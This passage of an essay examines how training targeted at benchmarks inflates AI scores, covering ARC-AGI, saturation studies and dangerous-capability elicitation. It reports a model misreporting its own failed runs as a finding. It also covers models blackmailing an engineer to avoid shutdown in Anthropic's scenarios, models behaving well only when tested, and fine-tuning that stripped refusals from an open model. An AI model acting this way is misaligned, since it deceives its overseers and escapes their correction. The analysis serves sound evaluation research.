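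The remainder could be general ability from more or better training data, or it could be preparation. All 19 groups use multiple-choice questions. In the equal-preparation experiments, familiarity with that format explained much of newer models' apparent lead on MMLU. Skill at multiple choice would appear in a factor analysis as a broad ability because it raises every score.

Comparing a model's scores across benchmarks can detect only some targeting. If a developer prepares for one test, the model may score higher on it than its other results predict. If the developer prepares for all the tests, the scores rise together and the gains look like general ability.

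Kearns also checked whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a group of questions left out of the analysis. For each group, Kearns fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores and tested it on the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new method, 1.47 for one based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The new method did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of the difference came from a single group.

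The sample is also less varied than one would expect from 4,395 models. Kearns kept every model with complete results, whereas Ilić and Gignac, using an earlier version of the same leaderboard, had reduced their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

### When private tests stop separating models

If targeting depended on seeing the questions, private benchmarks should remain useful for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, looked for this difference in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are near the highest that seems achievable. They measure this with an index:

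S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

Here, s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when the top five scores are too close together to tell apart and close to 0 when they are well separated.

The researchers counted 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 were private, and if two of those were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The index also measures how close scores were at one moment, so it can't show that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones.

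Akhtar and colleagues also chose an unusual standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20. If the top model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth scores 85%, the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With the full 400 questions in the formula, the index would be about 0.01. When the researchers recalculated the index for all the benchmarks using the full number of questions, the benchmarks' order stayed similar, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five.

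In the study, older benchmarks and those with fewer questions were more saturated. The result for question count is partly built into the formula, because a smaller test has a larger standard error. The effect of age was modest. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

Even a precise finding that private benchmarks saturate as often as public ones would be weak evidence about targeting. Developers usually know what kind of questions a private benchmark contains, even if they can't see the questions themselves, and can train on similar data. A private benchmark can also saturate because models have mastered the task, which would be real progress. The index can also be high when the best models all do equally badly. If just one company targeted a benchmark, its model might score well above the others, which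 would make the benchmark look less saturated.

The finding is weak evidence against the idea that leaked questions are the main reason benchmarks saturate, because it covers only four private benchmarks. It would be more informative to follow the same models over several years on public and private questions from a single benchmark.

### Two tied models at work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, which is closer to an unusual benchmark than most published tests are. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch AI listed the requirements it would expect an employee's work to meet on each task, and a model's score was the percentage it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely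 hand the task over to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with an average of 65%. Any human work with that score would have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of its runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a graphic it was asked to design in Epoch AI's style. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgment.

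*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on Epoch AI's tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. Neither model met the standard expected of an employee on any task.

The 17-point gap is uncertain because it may be an average over only about 11 tasks, if November's test was the same size as October's. With that many tasks, if the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. Chance alone would then be unlikely to produce a 17-point gap, but the true gap could be only a few points.

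Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate a model's usefulness at work. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier AI instead of with people, they tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes target them in training. Any of these could explain why both models fell short of the employee standard. But targeting could explain the gap between the two models only if it raised Astra's index score more than Fable's.

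Results on another new test make that explanation less likely. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, released GDPx in November 2026, with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it did badly at software engineering. If Astra's index score had been mostly inflation, it should have trailed Fable 5.2 here as well. It seems more likely that the two models have different strengths, which a single index number doesn't show.

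The contingent reading predicts different strengths, but these don't show how far either model's skills extend beyond its training. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the leading models to have the most impact, and developers probably invest heavily in the same fields. Astra's lead on GDPx could therefore come from targeted work on those kinds of tasks, even if nobody at OpenAI had seen the test.

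## How have the ARC-AGI tests dealt with targeting?

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, has worked harder than most benchmark owners to keep targeted gains out of its scores. It has hidden puzzles from developers, replaced the test twice and rewritten the rules for running it. These measures work fairly well against memorized answers but much less well against practice on similar puzzles, which the foundation cannot see.

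### Puzzles with an unstated rule

Chollet published the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People see colored squares. Language models usually get the same grids as numbers, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a color. A very easy puzzle might look like this, with slashes between the rows:

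| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 0 3 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 / 0 0 3 / 0 0 3 |
| Second example | 6 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 6 0 0 / 6 0 0 / 6 0 0 |
| Test | 0 4 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | ? |

The colored cell extends to the bottom of the grid, so every row of the answer is 0 4 0. Real grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every puzzle has a different rule. Chollet and colleagues say the puzzles require only ideas that children typically pick up before age four, such as what counts as an object. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

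Early language models scored close to zero, with GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. Programs written for the test did far better. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. The top entry in the 2024 competition scored 53.5% by training a model further on each new puzzle's examples. A system could therefore score well on ARC without being generally capable.

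### o3-preview and 300 practice puzzles

In December 2024, ARC Prize announced that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, now known as o3-preview, had scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles. It scored 87.5% in a second run with about 172 times as much computing. The figures in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) work out to about 335,000 tokens per puzzle for the first run and 57 million for the second.

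According to the announcement, OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it didn't know how much the training had helped.

OpenAI employees played down o3's training on ARC-AGI puzzles. One wrote that o3 was a fully general model, that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of its training data, and that the company had done no extra fine-tuning of the final version for such puzzles.

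Critics pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how it used the puzzles. If the model attempted each one many times during reinforcement learning, the puzzles might have had a large effect even if they were a tiny share of the data. Critics also objected to comparing o3's score with those of older language models that, as far as anyone knew, had not been trained on the puzzles. They asked why OpenAI had not published a score for o3 without that training if it did just as well.

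Defenders replied that a public training set is meant to be trained on, and Chollet agreed. Competition entrants had trained on the same puzzles for years without anyone complaining, and people also practise before they do most things well.

OpenAI broke no rule, as its defenders said, but that doesn't settle what the score means. A model could not learn the hidden puzzles' rules from the 300 puzzles, but it could learn what sort of rule to look for, such as reflecting a shape or filling a gap. ARC Prize also reported that a large ensemble of competition entries could reach 81% on hidden puzzles. Systems built for the test could therefore score about as well as o3-preview, so its score alone did not prove general ability.

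The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 might have settled the matter, because OpenAI said it had not trained that model directly on ARC-AGI. It scored much lower, but it also differed in other ways, which ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists:

| | o3-preview | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private score on ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium effort |
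| Direct training on the puzzles | 300 puzzles | None, according to OpenAI |
| Computing during the test | Up to near the maximum possible | Less than o3-preview could use |
| Kind of model | Text only | A different model, which also handles images and has training for chat and other products |

Any of these differences could explain the lower scores. A run at high effort might have narrowed the difference in computing, but the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but they tended to be easier puzzles, because answers to those came back sooner. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. To measure what the 300 puzzles contributed, OpenAI would need to test the same model with and without them, using the same amount of computing.

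Still, the released o3, which wasn't directly trained on the puzzles, scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o. Most of the progress since GPT-4o therefore probably didn't depend on direct training. This evidence is imperfect because the public puzzles had been online for five years, and ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely.

The released o3 also scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize had introduced a month earlier. The new test still used grid puzzles, but their rules had several steps, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. Because the new test was so much harder, the drop from 53% on the first test is not evidence that the earlier score was inflated.

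### What the colors gave away

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 soon rose as well. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%. In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) concluded that developers' models were overfitting to both grid tests, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell".

Its evidence came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of digits, in a prompt that did not mention ARC-AGI or any colors. The model's reasoning still included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", which match the colors ARC-AGI uses for those digits.

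Nothing about the number 3 suggests green, so the model had almost certainly learned the convention from material about ARC-AGI and recognized the format. The example doesn't show that Google generated practice puzzles or that any hidden puzzle had leaked. Researchers have been publishing code and papers about these puzzles since 2019, and a model could pick up the colors from ordinary web pages. Knowing the colors hardly helps with finding a puzzle's rule. ARC Prize believes that this kind of exposure helps models solve the puzzles, but says it is not sure how much.

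The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could go much further. A model writes new puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. Most hidden puzzles would then resemble something the model had practised, even if none had leaked.

Nvidia's team openly used generated puzzles to win the 2025 competition, scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters. ARC Prize suspects that the largest developers have also trained their models intensively on such puzzles, but it has no direct evidence.

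Keeping puzzles secret gives little protection against this method if the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones. The foundation responded by making its next hidden set deliberately different from anything it published.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on March 25. It consists of 135 small video games, played on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colors. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. Only 25 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private.

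ARC Prize hired eleven game developers and tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a check, it looked at whether one program could solve two of the games in at most half the combined length of two separate programs. If so, the two games were probably too similar.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people playing the game for the first time:

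level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

The human figure comes from a fairly efficient player, not the best one. If that player needs 10 actions to finish a level, a model that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and a model that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score for beating the human figure is capped. A total of 30% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 30% of the games.

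When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

### Two kinds of overfitting

ARC Prize sees general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that a system "was not specifically designed or trained for". It therefore announced that its official leaderboard would try to discount gains from direct targeting of ARC-AGI-3, "to the extent possible".

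Task-specific overfitting means training or designing an agent with knowledge of particular public games and then testing it on those games. To show how easy this is, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

Domain-specific overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on many lookalike games or building strategies for such games into its harness. The agent may be good at games it has never seen, but ARC Prize still wants to discount its score, because the foundation is trying to measure how well a system handles situations its developer did not prepare it for.

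Almost everyone would discount the score of the program that replays human moves. Discounting domain-specific preparation is more debatable because the agent has learned a real skill, although nobody needs an AI that is good at these particular games.

To enforce its decision, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt, with no tools and no special harness. It kept scores from public games off the official leaderboard and set up a separate community leaderboard for systems with custom harnesses.

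In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, ARC Prize's president, Gregory Kamradt, explained that the foundation decides what counts based on the API, the interface through which customers use a model. It accepts anything the company has built into a public product, because a product that serves many kinds of customer has to be fairly general. It does not accept clever prompts written by outsiders, and would not accept a special model that a company offered only for this test.

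These rules are much better at excluding a specialized harness than specialized training. A company could mix a million lookalike games into the training of its main model, sell that model to everyone, and still comply with the rules. Kamradt said the foundation always asks developers whether and how they have explicitly trained on ARC, so that it can at least be open about what they say. The foundation has to rely on developers to answer truthfully.

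### One harness, two games

ARC Prize defended its ban on harnesses with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

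Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the two results don't support the foundation's conclusion that success on games a harness's designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. On TR87, the harness helped enormously even though the game was new to its designers. The experiment shows that a harness can help far more with some games than with others. It also shows, as ARC Prize points out, that the model could read the grids and choose good moves once it had the right support.

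Much of that support helped the model with memory. The record of a game quickly becomes too long for a model to process at once, so Duke's harness let the model write code to search and reorganize its history. This kind of help would be useful on many long tasks, so it is hard to call domain-specific.

### OpenAI's argument about memory

OpenAI made a similar argument in July 2026. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, 7.8%, to the harness. The model had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and overfitting to the grid puzzles could also explain such a contrast.

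The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted its oldest parts.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. One, retained reasoning, keeps the model's earlier thinking. The other, compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

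The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%. That comparison is unfair to Opus 5 because OpenAI used the public games and the official leaderboard uses the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official test.

In response, Chollet ruled out any harness built specially for the test or containing information about its format. He accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its API customers could use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

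This is a sensible line, partly because outsiders can check most of it. They can see whether a setting is available to every customer and whether it contains instructions for playing grid games. OpenAI looked for better settings after a disappointing score, which is a mild form of targeting. But it chose settings that were already in its products, so the higher score is closer to what its customers get.

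Chollet's distinction applies only to what surrounds the model, so a developer could use only general settings and still have trained the model on games similar to those in the test.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games for each reasoning effort:

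| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher at the lowest effort setting with OpenAI's memory features than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The headline figure of 99.9% is the best of six runs, but reporting the best run makes little difference because the worst scored 96.7%.

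OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. The gap is also large with the memory settings on, although Sol's 38.3% in that condition comes from the public games. Better memory explains the difference between Astra's two scores, but not why Astra did so much better than Sol.

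Other companies have reached similar scores with an older model. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% without a harness from Nvidia and cleared every level with it. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, report that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their own harness. These results are weaker evidence than Astra's if they come from the public games, which a harness's designers can study in advance.

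Neither OpenAI's launch post nor ARC Prize's report says whether OpenAI had trained Astra on games like these. OpenAI's assurance that it did not target the test covers only the two memory settings. ARC Prize had published what OpenAI told it about o3-preview's training, so it is a pity that its report on Astra contains nothing similar.

The answer would affect how to interpret the most striking result. With the memory features, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The people who set that baseline were playing each game for the first time. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes during a game, but it can't measure how many games the model played in training. A model could therefore need few actions because it understands new games very quickly, or because it learns more slowly but has practised on many similar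 games and knows what to try first.

Astra's notes provide some evidence that it was working things out as it played. It invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans, such as "retract10 to2" for a change to one of a game's mechanisms. In a separate setup that let it run code, it began one maze-like game by writing a program to find its way around, and later added rules for combat and moving patrols. This doesn't look like replaying memorized solutions, but practice on similar games could have taught a model to work this way.

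Some of the people behind ARC-AGI-3 had expected it to last longer. In the spring, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for it, told Push to Talk that he thought only a system built on "a completely new paradigm" would master the test. He did not expect a large AI company to master it by using more money and computing power, though he stressed that this was his personal view. ARC Prize had also expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could solve.

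Chollet was more careful about what success would mean. In March, he told Fast Company Middle East that one condition for a model to solve the games "the right way" was that it do so "without training on millions of games" (*A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*).

Just over five months after launch, the best official score had risen from 0.5% to 62.7%, or 99.9% with memory features. Donkers's forecast looks wrong unless Astra works very differently from earlier models, and OpenAI says Astra came from advances in familiar areas such as pretraining and reinforcement learning. Whether Astra met Chollet's condition depends on training data that only OpenAI can see. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress toward generalization but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

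### What the current rules can catch

Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation labels results from the two harnesses separately. Companies must agree not to retain the semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize plans to release a new version of the test roughly once a year. If it has reason to believe that someone has targeted its evaluation sets, it will investigate, and it may remove the results or ban the developer. But the policy doesn't define targeting, so it is unclear whether training on lookalike games would count.

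Some rules are also applied loosely. The policy limits the cost of a single semi-private run to $10,000, but each of the twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000.

The policy includes a numerical check for overfitting. When ARC Prize verifies an open-source system that someone has submitted, it compares the system's scores on public and semi-private tasks. It accepts a new score only if the two are close enough:

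| Test | Set that the policy calls harder | Largest accepted difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | 10 percentage points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Neither, since the two are closely matched | 3 percentage points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Public | 15 percentage points |

This check should catch a system that has memorized the public puzzles. For example, a system that scored 80% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 50% on the semi-private ones would fail. The check can't detect preparation that helps equally on both sets. o3-preview's cheaper run scored 82.8% on the public evaluation puzzles and 75.7% on the semi-private ones, which is within the accepted range. Its 300 practice puzzles came from a separate training set, so they could have raised both scores.

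ARC Prize also tracks the gap between the two sets over time. It warns that a narrowing gap can mean the semi-private tasks have leaked or models have overfit to them. But the gap also narrows when models can solve nearly every task, as they can on ARC-AGI-1, where Astra scores 98.5%.

The range for ARC-AGI-2 is so tight that a system could fail by bad luck alone. The semi-private set has 120 puzzles, so a system that can solve about half of such puzzles will often score four or five points above or below its true level.

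For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation has contradicted itself about which games are harder. Its April 2026 paper says the public games are intentionally easier for both people and AI, and the private ones are significantly more difficult. In a later policy, the foundation says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that it expects higher semi-private scores, but gives no reason for the change. Perhaps the paper described what the designers intended and the policy reflects later results, but Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official test fit the paper better.

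The contradiction matters because the check depends on knowing how the two scores should differ for a system that has not memorized any of the public games. Suppose the public games are harder, and such a system scores 50% on them and 60% on the semi-private ones. Another system that has memorized parts of the public games might score 60% on both. Its scores would match even though memorization had raised the public one by 10 points.

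## Does the answer change when the test measures danger or good behaviour?

ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. Someone testing whether a model could help make a weapon has to do the opposite and prepare the model as well as possible, because a criminal might do the same. Preparation is a bigger problem in tests of good behaviour than in tests of mathematics or coding, because a model can learn to behave well in the tested situations and nowhere else.

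### What a model could do with preparation

Several AI companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for extra precautions. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) explains that companies test models for these abilities and use the results to decide what to do next. If a test makes a model look weaker than it is, the company may release it without the precautions it needs.

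A model may score far below what it can do because it refuses to answer, misreads the instructions or lacks a tool it needs. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance on a task. They rewrite prompts, add tools, let the model try several times or train it further. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would.

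When a test measures danger, different parts of a gain are worth counting. Suppose practice teaches a model to stop refusing and to format its answers properly, and its score on a hacking test rises by 20 points. Someone comparing general ability would put most of those points in T, the test-specific part. But a risk evaluator should count all 20, because an attacker could give the model the same practice. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this kind of elicitation as setting an upper limit on what a human adversary could get from a model. Points from memorized answers still should not count, because the attacker's real target won't be on the test.

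Evaluators therefore need to practise on the right kind of problem without using the final test items. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, suggests some rules of thumb. Evaluators can use a handful of items to explore how the model behaves, 70% to 80% to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. Holding back so few items makes the final score less precise. A 200-item test would leave 40 to 60 items for it, and a score of 50% on 50 items has a standard error of about 7 points.

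How hard an evaluator should try to elicit dangerous capabilities from a model depends on whom they are worried about. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A good prompt and a web browser may be enough to imitate an amateur, but a well-funded group could retrain any model whose weights are public.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

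In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights, so it could not stop anyone from retraining them. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) fine-tuned the larger model for biology and for cybersecurity to imitate an attacker. They assumed the attacker had expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not have built such a model from scratch.

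They used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing harmful requests. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges. They reserved the professional-level challenges for the final hacking test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

Biology scores rose a lot. On one set of written questions, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the prepared model beat the human expert baseline. The prepared model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for that task.

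Cybersecurity scores hardly moved. The small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it got hints. The researchers think most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and from browsing. Neither helped with hacking, because the model already complied with those requests and usually chose not to browse. It failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up on good approaches too early.

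The researchers compared the prepared model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for both risks. The prepared model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the prepared model did not reach the High threshold for either risk.

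That conclusion depends on how well the researchers prepared the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their harness simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI also had an interest in a reassuring result, but the researchers did not prepare rival open models in the same way, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The cybersecurity result has also dated quickly, since GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench a year later.

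*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside evaluators of closed models often get limited access, information and time. Too little targeting is therefore a common source of error in danger tests.

### Passing the test and doing the task

A model prepared for a test of dangerous ability may score well and still be of little use for the real task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared test scores with usefulness in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers had chosen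 models with strong scores on biology benchmarks.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that the models helped. People with models did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through each one. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

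On-screen tests give a different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and participants in the laboratory trial had trouble getting accurate answers on some tasks. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial used mid-2025 models that nobody had fine-tuned for the work, so it is a poor guide to what a prepared 2026 model could do. But it does show why *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring directly how much more harm a person could do with a model than with existing tools.

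Until such trials are common, evaluators should treat low and high scores differently. A model that does badly on hacking tests after serious preparation probably lacks skills that a real attack needs. But a model that does well might still fail in a real attack, so a high score is a good reason for precautions and further testing, not proof that the model is dangerous.

### Training a model to pass a behaviour test

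Preparing a model for a test can reveal what it is able to do, but not what it tends to do. If an evaluator trained a model to blackmail people and it then did so, the result would not show whether the original model would have. When a test measures good behaviour, the worry is that the model has been trained to behave well on that test.

In 2025, Anthropic published fictional scenarios in which a model working as an agent can achieve a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models from several companies sometimes acted unethically in these scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix the problem. Its main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

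The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 for the test. They had Claude generate scenarios with a structure similar to the test's, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on those. The misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. It fell much further when the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice. To get such responses, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions about ethics while it wrote them, then removed the instructions before training.

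They also tried data that looked quite unlike the test, namely conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the target test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
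| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on advice and training on the larger set of scenarios worked equally well on the target test. But the researchers also ran a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result.

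Anthropic's released models differ in a similar way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

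The narrow fix did more damage than an ordinary inflated score because it removed a warning sign. Anthropic had learned of a wider problem from a high blackmail rate, and training on similar scenarios lowered that rate while leaving much of the problem in place.

The advice data also produced a targeted gain, because the researchers were trying to fix this behaviour and compared many versions of the data by their scores on the target test. Their 1% misbehaviour rate is more believable than the other 1% because of the audit and because the training conversations look so little like the test. The quality of the advice also mattered. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

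Even someone who read all the examples of good behaviour might not be able to predict what a model learned from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed.

Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly for a behaviour test when the problem is narrow, such as a single known trick for getting harmful answers. The test then covers nearly the whole problem, so a better score means that most of the problem is gone.

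A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this can happen even if the model never mentions being tested. The models in Anthropic's experiments had finished pretraining before the company published its scenarios, so they could not have been exposed to the published scenarios during pretraining, though newer models might have been.

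Sample size is another limit. If a model does not misbehave in 300 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1%, and that figure applies only to the kinds of situation tested.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Incidental gains on behaviour tests can also mislead. A model may score higher on a safety benchmark simply because it understands the questions better.

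Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this in dozens of models. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, and checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. For around half of the safety benchmarks, the link was strong. The researchers use "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. These are some of their correlations for chat models, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour:

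| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that aim to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
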